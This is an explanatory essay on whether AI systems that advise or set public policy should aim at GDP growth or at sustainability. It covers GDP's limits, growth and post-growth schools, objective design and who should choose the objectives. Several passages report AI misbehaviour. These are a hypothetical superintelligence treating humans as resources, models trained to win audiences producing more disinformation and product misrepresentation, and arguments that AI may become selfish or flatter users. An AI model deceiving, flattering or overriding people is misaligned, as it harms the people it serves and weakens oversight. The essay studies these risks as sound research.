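# Should AI steer societies from economic growth towards sustainability, and who would decide?

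## Economic growth, welfare indicators and what it means to give an AI an objective

Economic growth is the inflation-adjusted rise in a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services it produces in a period. For several decades most governments have treated growth as a main measure of their performance, and for about as long critics have wanted them to put health, wellbeing and a stable environment first. Artificial intelligence (AI) bears on this dispute because a system that recommends or sets public policies needs a standard for judging which policies are better. Someone has to specify that standard or accept whatever one the system picked up in training. Some people would direct AI towards sustainability, others would keep growth as its main aim, and others would limit AI to supplying information and leave the choice of aims to people.

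### What GDP counts and what it leaves out

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up value added, which is what each producer sells minus what it buys from other producers. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for £30, the miller sells the flour to a baker for £50, and the baker sells the bread for £90. They have added £30, £20 and £40 of value, so GDP rises by £90, the price of the bread. To measure growth, statisticians then remove the effect of changing prices.

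The people who designed GDP wanted to track the scale of economic activity, but it has since become the best-known welfare indicator, a statistic people use to judge how well a nation is doing. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators to use alongside it. The report says that policymakers now use GDP to allocate resources, financial markets use it to gauge prospects, and the media use it as shorthand for progress. It also credits rising output with paying for health systems and schools, and so indirectly helping to lengthen lives and reduce infant deaths. As a welfare indicator, GDP is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics, notes that compilers of national accounts routinely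 advise against treating GDP as a direct measure of wellbeing.

GDP excludes unpaid work at home, such as care, cooking, cleaning and driving relatives around. Britain's Office for National Statistics values this work at the market price of similar services. Its December 2025 release put the total for 2023 at £1.7 trillion, equal to 61 per cent of GDP. Including this work makes the economy look far larger but barely changes its long-run growth. Between 2014 and 2023, GDP grew by 47 per cent in current prices, while GDP plus unpaid household work grew by 46 per cent. The omission matters more during an upheaval. In 2020, when schools closed and families took over much of the childcare, the value of unpaid household work rose by 2 per cent and reached 66 per cent of GDP.

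Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, point out in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* that GDP rises when loggers fell a forest and when crews clean up an oil spill, but not when the forest stays standing. GDP counts the timber as production and subtracts nothing for the lost trees. The 2025 rulebook partly corrects this. According to the OECD's *Measuring Natural Resources in the National Accounts*, statistical offices should in future also publish the growth of net domestic product, which deducts worn-out equipment and the depletion of natural resources. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts, which oversees the rulebook, describes net domestic product as the conceptually preferred basis for measuring growth, to be used alongside GDP rather than in its place. Countries aim to complete the change by 2030. Even then, a deduction for lost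 timber will not cover everything a forest did, such as sheltering wildlife or slowing floods.

An oil spill's effect on GDP depends partly on who pays for the clean-up. If a government pays, the work counts as a public service and GDP goes up. If the oil company hires a contractor, the fee is a cost of the company's production, so the contractor's value added rises and the company's falls. Lost fishing and tourism may also lower GDP. GDP never counts the dead seabirds or the fouled beach. A country that spends money to get back to where it started can therefore record higher output than one that had no spill.

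### Kuznets's warning

People have doubted that such totals measure welfare for as long as the totals have existed. During the Great Depression, the US Senate asked for estimates of national income, and the economist Simon Kuznets led the work. The US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) reached the Senate in January 1934. Kuznets explained in a shorter bulletin on the findings, *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934), that the measure added up commodities and services at market value and then subtracted the materials and equipment used up in producing them. It was a forerunner of GDP, which makes no deduction for worn-out equipment.

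The bulletin also shows that the measured size of the slump depended on how income was defined. Income paid out to individuals fell by 40 per cent between 1929 and 1932. Income produced, which also counts what businesses saved or lost, fell by 53 per cent. The purchasing power of income paid out fell by perhaps 25 per cent, after roughly adjusting for falling prices. Kuznets left out the rent that home-owners in effect pay themselves, about $2.7 billion in 1930, because he doubted that owning a home was participation in economic activity. National accountants now include this rent but still exclude home-cooked meals.

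Kuznets therefore warned the Senate that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above", as quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. Modern quotations, including the UN expert group's, often drop the last three words, which tie the warning to a particular definition and its gaps. The first gap Kuznets listed was unpaid work within families. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, an essay on the origins of the measure, reproduces his report's examples of bad inference: that a 30 per cent fall in national income means a 30 per cent fall in welfare, or that a nation with twice the income of another is twice as well off. Kuznets also thought that the mind's ability to reduce a complicated situation to a neat summary "becomes dangerous when not controlled in terms of definitely stated criteria". He added that the danger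 was greater with national income because opposing social groups fought over it, and oversimplifying an argument often made it more effective.

### Sustainability and the schools of thought on growth

Sustainability means meeting people's needs without degrading the natural systems and resources that future generations will depend on. The UN expert group describes it as safeguarding several kinds of capital: produced capital such as roads and machines, human capital such as skills and health, and social, institutional and natural capital. This description leaves open whether a gain in one kind can make up for a loss in another. A country that sells its forests and spends the money on universities has less natural capital and more human capital, so it may look sustainable if only the total matters. The group calls this a "sustainability mirage" and wants environmental limits that apply regardless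 of gains in other kinds of capital. Anyone who tells an AI to pursue sustainability also has to decide whether to allow such trade-offs.

Supporters of green growth hold that GDP can keep rising while environmental damage falls fast enough. This requires absolute decoupling, in which GDP grows while emissions fall. If GDP grows by 2 per cent and emissions by 1 per cent, the decoupling is only relative, and the damage still increases.

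Post-growth is a family of views that reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) gives three reasons for it: economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs, and growth in wealthy nations has been slowing anyway. Supporters of growth dispute the first two. The third is a different sort of reason, because someone could accept that growth is slowing and see that as a problem to solve.

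Of these approaches, degrowth is the one that plans a fall in production and consumption, with measures to share the burden fairly. It aims to reduce the scale of material activity, which is expected to lower GDP. A recession also lowers GDP, but it is unplanned.

Agrowth is neutral on whether GDP should rise or fall. The environmental economist Jeroen van den Bergh, its best-known advocate, wants governments to use direct instruments, such as a tax on pollution, and treat the effect on GDP as secondary. An agrowth government would keep a carbon tax that cut emissions whether it raised or lowered GDP. Some writers count agrowth as a kind of post-growth, but being indifferent to growth can lead to different policies from opposing it.

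### How an AI gets an objective

An AI system's objective is what its operators set it to achieve, in the form of a quantity to maximise or conditions to meet. A simple objective for public policy is a weighted sum:

score = *a* × income + *b* × health + *c* × environment

Each indicator here runs from 0 to 100, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. An invented example is the choice between a ring road and a tram line.

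| Policy | Income | Health | Environment | Score with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 70 | 50 | 40 | 65 | 53.3 |
| Tram line | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The two columns of scores use the same forecasts but lead to different recommendations. The ring road scores highest whenever the weight on income exceeds 0.6, if health and environment split the remaining weight equally. Data about roads or trams cannot show whether 0.6 is too high.

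The objective could also be a set of conditions. An operator who required every indicator to reach at least 45 would rule out the ring road, however much income it brought. Meeting several thresholds, instead of maximising one quantity, is called satisficing. The schools of thought on growth correspond roughly to different choices of objective. A supporter of green growth might maximise GDP under a falling limit on emissions. An agrowth objective would give GDP no weight, though it could still count things that money helps to buy, such as housing. A degrowth objective would cap energy and material use and set minimum living standards to be met within that cap.

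People can give the formula to a machine in several ways. A programmer can put it into optimisation software, which searches a list of policies for the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, which in this case is the formula's score. The system tries out policies, usually in a simulation, and shifts towards those that scored higher. With a language model, an AI system trained on text that answers questions and can act as an agent, an official may write the objective into the instructions in ordinary words. This leaves more to interpretation, because an instruction to favour "long-term prosperity" contains no weights and the model has to supply them.

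When a request leaves goals unstated, an AI system fills them in from its training. A language model first learns to predict a vast body of text, and developers then adjust it, often by rewarding the answers that human raters or other models prefer. This training gives it tendencies that nobody wrote down as aims. If most of the economic writing it learned from treats growth as good news, the model may do the same when a minister asks for a plan without naming a goal. A parliament can read an explicit objective, amend it or vote it down, but a learned tendency shows only in behaviour. Someone has to test for it, and it may persist even when the model is given an explicit objective. Explicit objectives also carry a risk, because a system that pushes hard on an indicator can make it a less reliable measure, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

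O'Neill and colleagues connect these tendencies to the economy in which companies build AI. The alignment problem is the challenge of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. O'Neill and colleagues think that developing highly capable AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would amount to training it to pursue growth. They argue for this but do not measure it. An economy's aims could enter a model only through the text, the ratings or the tasks that developers pay to have done, and experiments on existing models can check whether they do.

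### From answering questions to setting taxes

How much an objective matters depends on what the AI does with it. The roles below are listed from least to most powerful, with a tax on motor fuel as the example.

| Role | Example | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | A minister asks how an extra 5p a litre would affect poor households | Everything |
| Drafts policy | The system writes a bill to raise the tax | Whether to use the draft, and how to change it |
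| Ranks policies | The system scores six possible rates and lists them in order | Which rate to adopt |
| Sets policy within limits | The system resets the rate each month, between 50p and 60p | The limits, the objective and when to suspend the system |
| Sets policy without limits | The system picks any rate, and no one has to approve it | Whether to switch the system off |

Advisory AI, whose recommendations people may reject, includes the roles up to and including ranking options. Decision-making AI, which sets policy itself within delegated powers, includes the role in which the system resets the rate. The distinction is less clear in practice. A ministry that always adopts the top-ranked option has handed over the decision without saying so, and even a system that only answers questions has to judge which effects to mention.

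An AI system's power is also different from its sophistication. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish tool-like AI from agentic AI, which can act without human intervention. An agent might spend a week researching fuel taxes and produce only a non-binding memo, while fairly simple software on some American toll roads sets the price drivers pay and changes it every few minutes to keep traffic moving.

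In 2025, governments mostly used AI to advise rather than decide. In May, the British government reported the first live use of Consult, an AI tool that sorts replies to public consultations into themes, on a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials checked its output, and ministers still made the decision. Albania announced a larger role for AI in September, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Rama said it would take over decisions on public tenders step by step, to end corruption. But the decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, so Diella had less power than its title suggested. Sorting replies and judging tenders are also narrow tasks that do not require an AI to weigh a country's income against its forests.

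### Three separate questions

Disputes about AI and growth often fail to separate the questions of which objective is best, how much power the AI should have, and who may choose the objective. O'Neill and colleagues, for instance, answer all three together. They want economies to aim at human wellbeing within environmental limits, prefer tool-like systems to agentic ones, and want societies to govern AI as a commons, a resource held and managed jointly. A reader can accept any of these positions without accepting the others.

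Which objective is best depends partly on evidence, such as how fast emissions can fall while GDP rises, and partly on values, such as how much people alive today owe to people born in 2100. How much power to delegate to an AI depends on how often it errs, how soon anyone would notice, whether they could reverse the damage, and who would be held responsible. An economist who is sure that growth is the right aim may therefore still want the AI only to advise.

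Who decides what the AI should aim at is a question of legitimacy. Experts decide under an epistocratic approach, while the people affected decide under a democratic one. Someone who favours strict environmental limits but believes that only an elected parliament may impose them must accept that the parliament might vote for growth. Conversely, if a finance ministry wrote sound environmental limits into its software without telling anyone, the objective would be defensible, but nobody would have authorised the ministry to choose it.

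## The case for directing AI towards sustainability instead of growth

Supporters of this position worry less about what a government might tell an AI to do than about the economy in which companies build and use it. They expect that companies competing to grow will use AI to do so, and that the harm to people and nature will increase as AI becomes more capable. In an early version of the argument, the ecologist Salvador Pueyo asked what would happen if AI worked exactly as its makers intended.

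### Pueyo's thought experiment

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) describes a scenario in which a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at pursuing almost any goal, arrives in a neoliberal economy. Governments in such an economy mainly support markets and avoid interfering in them. In this scenario, engineers have already solved the technical alignment problem, so the danger does not come from faulty software or a malicious programmer.

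Several schools of economics hold that firms in capitalist markets tend to maximise their growth. This may be because managers want to run bigger firms, but Pueyo prefers an evolutionary explanation: the firms that grow fastest come to make up more of the economy, whatever their managers want. Growth depends heavily on retained earnings, the money a firm keeps after paying everyone else, because the firm can spend it on expansion. For all firms together, Pueyo writes retained earnings (*RE*) as:

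*RE* = *F*(*R*, *L*, *K*, *E*) − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

| Term | Meaning | Where competition leads in the thought experiment |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | The value of what firms produce | As much output as possible from the available inputs |
| *R* | Natural resources | Less use per product, but possibly more in total |
| *E* | The state of the environment, which affects production | Widespread ecological disruption |
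| *wL* | Wages (*w*) times labour (*L*) | Machines replace people, or wages fall to the minimum needed to survive and work |
| *iK* | Dividends and interest that households receive on capital (*K*), which includes intelligent machines | Payments to households fall towards zero |
| *δK* | Wear on that capital | Longer-lasting equipment, except where rivals force quick replacement |
| *g* | Taxes, minus what firms receive from government | An amount that firms negotiate with governments |

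The equation doesn't deduct damage to nature separately, so the damage lowers retained earnings only if it reduces output or a government taxes it.

Competition can lead a growing firm to dominate its market even if neither its managers nor its AI ever adopted growth as a goal. In an invented example, two firms each produce £100 million of value. The first pays £55 million in wages, £15 million to owners and lenders, £15 million to replace worn-out equipment and £10 million in tax, which leaves £5 million. The second uses AI to cut its wage bill by £5 million and pays its owners and lenders £5 million less, so it keeps £15 million and can invest three times as much in expansion. After enough years, the second firm dominates the market.

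Pueyo applies this reasoning even to the rich. AI would replace senior managers, and firms that paid dividends to households would lose out to firms that had no real owners or were owned by other firms. With wages at a minimum and no dividends, demand would come mostly from firms buying things to expand, which would serve no human purpose. Pueyo finds some hope in this because powerful people would share the danger and might therefore support change.

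One reply, similar to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that an AI economy could become so large that even a tiny share of it would make anyone rich. Pueyo answers that growth might come mainly from online services while food stayed scarce. Food prices would then rise, and a tiny share of total income would buy very little food.

Pueyo's thought experiment assumes almost no political limits on firms and almost no limits on technology, so it describes what unrestrained competition might do and is not a forecast. Pueyo also concedes that faster growth for each firm may not add up to faster growth for the whole economy. For example, firms that cut wages reduce what one another's customers can spend. The argument therefore supports a conclusion about firms expanding at the expense of people and nature better than one about GDP.

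*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a related argument that assumes neither superintelligence nor a neoliberal government. It argues that economies serve people fairly well because they depend on people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to paying for labour. If AI replaced most workers, households would lose income, and firms would have less reason to make what households want. GDP could still rise quickly while more and more activity went into, for example, computing infrastructure for other AI systems. GDP would then be a poor guide for an AI, though this does not establish that sustainability should replace it.

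Pueyo proposes changing what competition rewards. Minimum standards would not be enough, because firms would still be under pressure to grow and would use their influence to weaken the standards. Pueyo suggests using Christian Felber's "common good balance sheet", in which firms would report on their social and environmental performance using indicators the public had helped design. Ideally, independent auditors would check the results. Customers and public agencies could then favour firms that paid well and used few resources, so that these firms grew faster than their rivals.

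### The economic alignment argument

O'Neill and colleagues extend the concern from Pueyo's extreme scenario to today's economies. They argue that these economies pursue growth at the expense of wellbeing and the environment, and that competition, profit and speed drive AI development. AI built under those incentives is therefore unlikely to serve wellbeing or the environment. They conclude that people must align the economy with human values before they can align AI with them.

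They most fear artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any intellectual task a human can. They warn that if developers trained it on the idea of endless growth, a later superintelligent version might treat humans as resources for its own expansion.

O'Neill and colleagues also make an argument that applies whatever goals an AI has. Forecasts of AI's effect on GDP range from a few per cent over a decade to explosive growth. They expect that, if growth were explosive, the extra production would outweigh any savings from cleaner technology. They point to the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper or easier, so people use more of it. When the rebound is large enough to raise total resource use, economists call it the Jevons paradox.

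Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, gives self-driving cars as an example. One study estimated that better fuel economy would cut a car's operating emissions by 21 per cent on average. But people may travel further when they do not have to drive, and estimates of the increase in household mileage range from 2 to 47 per cent. Together, these figures imply that operating emissions would fall by about 19 per cent at the low end of that range and rise by about 16 per cent at the high end. The saving would disappear once driving increased by roughly 27 per cent. The same study found that self-driving electric cars may emit about 8 per cent more than their ordinary counterparts when manufacturing, extra travel and new infrastructure are included. Such a rebound can cancel an environmental gain, but it does not always do so, and its size has to be measured in each case.

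### Satisficing and the Doughnut

O'Neill and colleagues want AI to satisfice, which means aiming for enough, instead of optimise. They use Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI with the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips, which turns all available matter into paperclips, people included, because nothing in its only goal defines how many are enough. O'Neill and colleagues see the same flaw in telling an AI to maximise GDP.

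In their version of satisficing, doing very well on one threshold cannot make up for failing another, and the system pushes no single aim to an extreme. They say this involves more than finding any policy that passes, or optimising until the minimums are met and then stopping. This leaves open how a system should choose among policies that all pass. It could rank them by another measure, which would bring back a quantity to maximise, or it could let people choose from the whole set.

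They take the thresholds from the Doughnut, a diagram devised by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks social minimums, such as health, education and access to energy, and its outer ring marks ecological ceilings on pressures such as climate change, water use and nutrient pollution. A society is in the Doughnut when everyone meets the social minimums and no ceiling has been crossed.

O'Neill and colleagues apply the Doughnut to a hypothetical path for AI development in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It also eases the pressure from land conversion and nutrient pollution but adds to climate change and water use. The Doughnut shows each of these effects separately, so a government could see what gets worse and ask for changes to that part of the plan, whereas an average of the effects might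 look like progress.

Turning the Doughnut diagram into instructions for a machine is harder. Vrizzi and O'Neill (2025), in *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*, tried it on a toy model of an economy with one social indicator, one environmental indicator and two policy settings, consumption and resource efficiency. Only about 9 per cent of the combinations they sampled fell within the Doughnut. They used a simple classifier to locate this region, which required fairly high efficiency and moderate consumption. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent that reached the region from a distant starting point while avoiding settings they had marked as very bad.

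The agent's reward was a "Doughnut score", based on how far each indicator is above or below its threshold. If every threshold is met, the score is a weighted average of those distances, but if any is missed, only the shortfalls count. For example, if the two indicators have equal weights, and the social one is 0.5 above its threshold while the environmental one is 0.1 below, an ordinary average would be +0.2. The Doughnut score is −0.05 because the social gain cannot offset the environmental shortfall.

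Inside the Doughnut, however, a strong result on one indicator can still offset a weak result on another. A policy that beats the social threshold by 0.5 and the environmental one by only 0.02 scores 0.26, while a more balanced policy that beats them by 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.25. The agent would select the first policy, even though it leaves almost no environmental margin. Vrizzi and O'Neill acknowledge that a single score is not fully consistent with the Doughnut, which does not allow indicators to offset each other, and they are looking for alternatives. The experiment shows that software can search for policies within limits, but the agent was still a maximiser, so it does not show that anyone has built a system that satisfices in the full sense.

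### Resource caps and tool-like AI

To stop rebounds, O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on how much energy or material an economy may use. For AI, a cap could limit the electricity that data centres consume or set a "compute budget", a ceiling on the amount of computation. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest Pigouvian taxes, which charge users for the environmental damage they cause. Under a cap, prices can change but use can't rebound past the chosen limit. A tax can't guarantee this because it fixes only the price.

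O'Neill and colleagues write that caps guarantee sustainability, but a cap does so only if the limit is low enough, governments enforce it, and it covers the activity that causes the damage. A cap on data centres would not stop an oil company from using AI to extract more oil. An economy-wide carbon cap would, but it would still allow GDP growth, so a supporter of green growth could vote for it. It also would not change any AI's objective, because a company could still tell its system to maximise profit within the cap. Pueyo would consider the cap incomplete for that reason.

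The argument that developers should put tool-like AI before agents draws on the social critic Ivan Illich, who contrasted tools that make people dependent with "convivial" tools that people control and that increase their independence. One model for such AI is "scientist AI", proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would explain the world without acting to change it. An existing example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and leaves researchers to decide how to use the predictions.

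Companies may not be able to follow this advice alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human supervision to lose business to firms that let AI decide, because the AI will eventually make faster and better commercial decisions. O'Neill and colleagues try to address this by changing who owns AI, which is a much larger reform than giving software a new objective. They suggest turning the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, and they see a strong case for national or international control, perhaps through a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

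### The Earth alignment principle

A proposal that asks for less economic change comes from Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*. They define Earth alignment as steering how people build, release and use AI so that it helps to keep the planet stable and well cared for, to humanity's benefit. Systems can be more or less aligned, and strong alignment means meeting three criteria throughout a system's life:

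- It helps speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least does not obstruct it.
- People have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and power does not become concentrated.
- It supports social cohesion, trust and access to reliable information.

The second and third criteria are included because protecting the planet requires cooperation. If AI tools mainly suit wealthy countries, other countries may change more slowly. If AI spreads disinformation, voters may stop trusting climate science or the institutions that act on it.

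Gaffney and colleagues are concerned with how people use AI as well as the electricity and water it consumes. They ask whether advertising, a business model that earns money by encouraging people to buy things, can ever be compatible with falling emissions. They want governments to consider classing AI systems as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" if they could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system. Companies would have to report on their environmental effects, including those of their business models, and investors would use Earth alignment as a criterion for funding.

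The principle is meant to go further than "do no harm" by using AI to advance sustainability. But systems can also meet the first criterion if they merely do not obstruct sustainability, which is close to doing no harm. The principle also lacks numerical thresholds that a regulator could use to determine when a system has failed. O'Neill and colleagues offer the Doughnut's indicators to fill that gap.

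Earth alignment does not require giving up on growth. The Exponential Roadmap Initiative, a climate organisation with which Gaffney is affiliated, later applied the idea to the largest data-centre companies. Its announcement, *New White Paper Calls on AI Hyperscalers to Align with Planetary Limits*, includes "fair and sustainable economic growth" among the things an Earth-aligned economy would support. People who disagree about GDP growth can therefore agree that AI should not destabilise the climate.

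### Who would make the decisions

O'Neill and colleagues imagine advanced AI tools that offer people a wide range of policies consistent with social and environmental sustainability. Citizens would deliberate on the options in public and then vote on them directly. The AI would only advise, however capable it became. Pueyo likewise wants democratic control over markets. None of these proposals would have an AI impose sustainability on an unwilling public.

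Pérez-Ortiz gives experts a larger role. Her proposal, Planet-Centered AI, would treat ecological limits as constraints on the design of AI systems. Experts would assess where AI could help most and what obstacles it faces, guided by goals that countries have agreed on, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Pérez-Ortiz thinks researchers otherwise choose problems because the data are easy to get. They often work with satellite images, for instance, and neglect soil health, which is harder to observe.

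Even under the more democratic plan, if the AI offers only sustainable policies, whoever defines "sustainable" limits the options before anyone votes. A majority that wanted faster growth and accepted more warming could not vote for that policy. O'Neill and colleagues partly answer this by saying that communities should decide together what is "enough". Voters could then set the limits as well as choose within them, but they might set them looser than scientists advise.

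### Does a growth-seeking economy produce a growth-seeking AI?

The claim that an AI will pursue growth because the economy it operates in does can mean several things. A model might acquire growth as a goal. It might have no such goal but be used by a company that wants to expand. Or competition might favour whichever companies use AI to expand fastest, as in Pueyo's thought experiment. Writers on the subject shift easily between these meanings. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, asserts that AI models tend to optimise for business value and so build growth imperatives into decisions. But a company can increase its business value by taking customers from a rival, without the economy growing.

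Only the idea that a model acquires the goal itself depends on how developers train the model. El and Zou (2025) give some evidence in *Moloch's Bargain* that commercial incentives can change a model's behaviour. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote competing messages, such as two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's comments. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after the training that included comments.

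| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

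Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The experiment supports part of the economic alignment argument, because rewarding models for winning customers and votes produced behaviour that nobody had requested. It did not test whether the models came to value economic growth or would recommend it to a government.

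El and Zou also rewarded their models directly for success with an audience, but a company that wants revenue need not train its models that way. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise its models' responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue. The document states what OpenAI intends and does not measure what the training does, and users who find a model helpful will also tend to bring in revenue. Still, it shows that a company's goal and its model's training objective can differ.

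Researchers also disagree about whether competition will make AI selfish. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolutionary forces could give the most influential AI agents selfish tendencies. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like domesticating animals, since people with foresight choose which systems to keep and can favour docile and obedient ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that developers select AI for usefulness, and expects this to make AI flatter users rather than want to dominate them.

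If the domestication argument is right, it weakens the fear that a superintelligent AI would pursue growth against everyone's wishes. It does much less to weaken Pueyo's argument, which is about selection among firms. A perfectly obedient AI could still help its firm cut wages, avoid taxes and use up more resources if the firm told it to.

O'Neill and colleagues also need to show that an economy devoted to "enough" would produce safer AI. They argue that the risks would probably be much lower because companies would no longer race for profit. But a cooperative in a post-growth economy could still train its AI to maximise a badly chosen reward. A parliament in a growth-seeking economy could also give an advisory system strict environmental limits without first reforming the whole economy.

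The right remedy depends on why an AI favours growth. If the tendency comes from training, developers can look for it in the model's answers and try to correct it. If it comes from competition between firms, retraining one company's model will not remove the pressure, and a company that adopted a satisficing AI (one that seeks a good enough result rather than the maximum) on its own could lose customers to rivals.

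## The case for keeping growth as the main objective

If an AI system does favour growth, many economists would see less need to correct it than O'Neill and colleagues do. They point to how people lived before economies grew. The economist Daniel Susskind (2024), in *We Must Change the Nature of Growth*, writes that about 8 in 10 people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with 1 in 10 today, while literacy rose from 1 in 10 people to 9 in 10. Susskind describes growth as associated with these gains, which is weaker than saying it caused them all. Still, a government that gave up growth would need another way to pay for better clinics and schools.

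Growth is also a practical objective for an AI. Statistical offices publish GDP regularly under shared rules, so officials can compare the AI's forecasts with what happened. But the strongest defences of growth start from something broader than GDP.

### Wealth Plus and human rights

The economist Tyler Cowen defends growth on moral grounds in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). Nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have no agreed way to add up the gains and losses. In a 2019 essay about the book for Cato Unbound, Cowen argues that this problem shrinks when the differences between societies are large. Almost everyone would be better off living in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, or in Denmark today than in Denmark in 1930. If much richer societies are better for nearly everyone, people should favour choices that sustain a higher rate of growth.

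By growth, Cowen means growth in "Wealth Plus", which adds leisure, household production and environmental amenities to the output that GDP measures. A review published by the Cato Institute points out that "Income Plus" would be a better name, because the measure covers what people produce over a period rather than what they own. A country that raised its GDP by abolishing weekends might not have grown by this measure, because its people would have lost leisure. The definition includes no weights for its components, so someone would have to put a value on an hour of leisure and a hectare of woodland before a computer could calculate Wealth Plus.

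Cowen also rules out any policy that violates an inviolable human right, however much income it would bring. The book calls this rule the "Principle of Growth Plus Rights", according to Econlib. Cowen does not list the rights it protects. In a podcast interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), he calls them a placeholder and gives only extreme examples of violations, such as torturing and killing babies. That may be enough for a philosophical argument, but the designers of an AI would need a list.

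Cowen says the growth must also be sustainable, meaning that civilisation has to survive as well as prosper. He thinks growth and stability usually go together. A richer country can defend itself, for example, and cutting air pollution makes workers healthier and more productive. Wiblin asked whether a society might need only enough growth to keep people hopeful, since going from 4 to 8 per cent a year might not make it any more stable. Cowen replied that the United States was nowhere near growing too fast, with growth of 2.7 per cent during a strong recovery. His reply leaves open how much growth would be enough, which supporters of satisficing want to know.

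### What one percentage point does over a century

Cowen's case depends heavily on compounding, in which each year's growth adds to an economy that earlier growth has already enlarged. The table shows how an income of £30,000 would grow at two different rates, after adjusting for inflation.

| Years from now | At 1 per cent a year | At 2 per cent a year | How much higher at 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
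| 25 | £38,500 | £49,200 | 28 per cent |
| 50 | £49,300 | £80,700 | 64 per cent |
| 100 | £81,100 | £217,300 | 168 per cent |

Income that grows by 1 per cent a year is 2.7 times as large after a century, while income that grows by 2 per cent a year is 7.2 times as large. Cowen writes in Cato Unbound that if the United States had grown by one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living. The argument matters most to people who, like Cowen, count the wellbeing of future generations as much as their own.

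The large gap appears only if the extra percentage point lasts. A reform that makes the economy 1 per cent bigger once, without changing its growth rate, leaves people only 1 per cent richer after a century. Cowen admits that economists know more about which policies damage growth than about which ones raise it. He thinks supporters of the best available idea should not be dogmatic about it, because it might have a 2 per cent chance of being right when its rivals have 1 per cent each. An AI that simply picked the option with the highest expected growth would choose that idea anyway, and its recommendation might look far more certain than it was.

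Compounding applies to damage too. If income per person rises 7.2-fold and population stays the same, damage per pound of output has to fall by 86 per cent just to keep total damage constant. At 1 per cent growth, it has to fall by 63 per cent.

Cowen's greatest worry about his own argument is that progress may not last. If civilisations tend to fall back to where they began, today's growth brings no lasting benefit. He also concedes that growth may be bad for animals, given factory farming, and that the book offers little guidance on weighing human interests against those of nature. Wealth Plus would value a forest for its benefits to people.

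### Pricing the damage and letting output grow

Economists who favour growth usually want separate policies for output and environmental damage. The government taxes or caps a harmful activity, and people and firms produce whatever is worth producing at the new prices. Officials don't need to decide which industries should shrink. Each firm knows its own costs, so the firms that can cut pollution cheaply do so, and the others pay.

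A hypothetical city asks an AI system for the cheapest way to heat a new district over 20 years, while its country is considering a carbon tax of £80 a tonne.

| | Gas boilers | Heat pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | £100 million | £120 million |
| Carbon dioxide emitted | 400,000 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes |
| Carbon tax | £32 million | £4 million |
| Cost after tax | £132 million | £124 million |

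The system recommends gas boilers without the tax and switches to heat pumps once the tax passes about £57 a tonne, although its objective is still to find the cheapest option. On this view, a country can keep income or profit as the objective of its AI systems and correct the prices they work with, which also corrects the decisions of people who don't use AI.

A tax of £40 would leave the boilers cheaper, so the approach works only if governments set the price high enough. Firms that would lose from a high price have reason to lobby against it, and Pueyo expects growing firms to have more and more influence.

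Susskind cites climate policy as evidence that the approach works. In 2008 the economist Nicholas Stern put the cost of cutting carbon emissions by 80 per cent at 2 per cent of GDP. By 2020, Britain's Climate Change Committee put the cost of eliminating them at 0.5 per cent. Susskind attributes the fall to two decades of taxes, subsidies, regulations and changing social norms, which gave people a reason to develop clean technology. The two estimates come from different sources, so differences in method may explain part of the fall.

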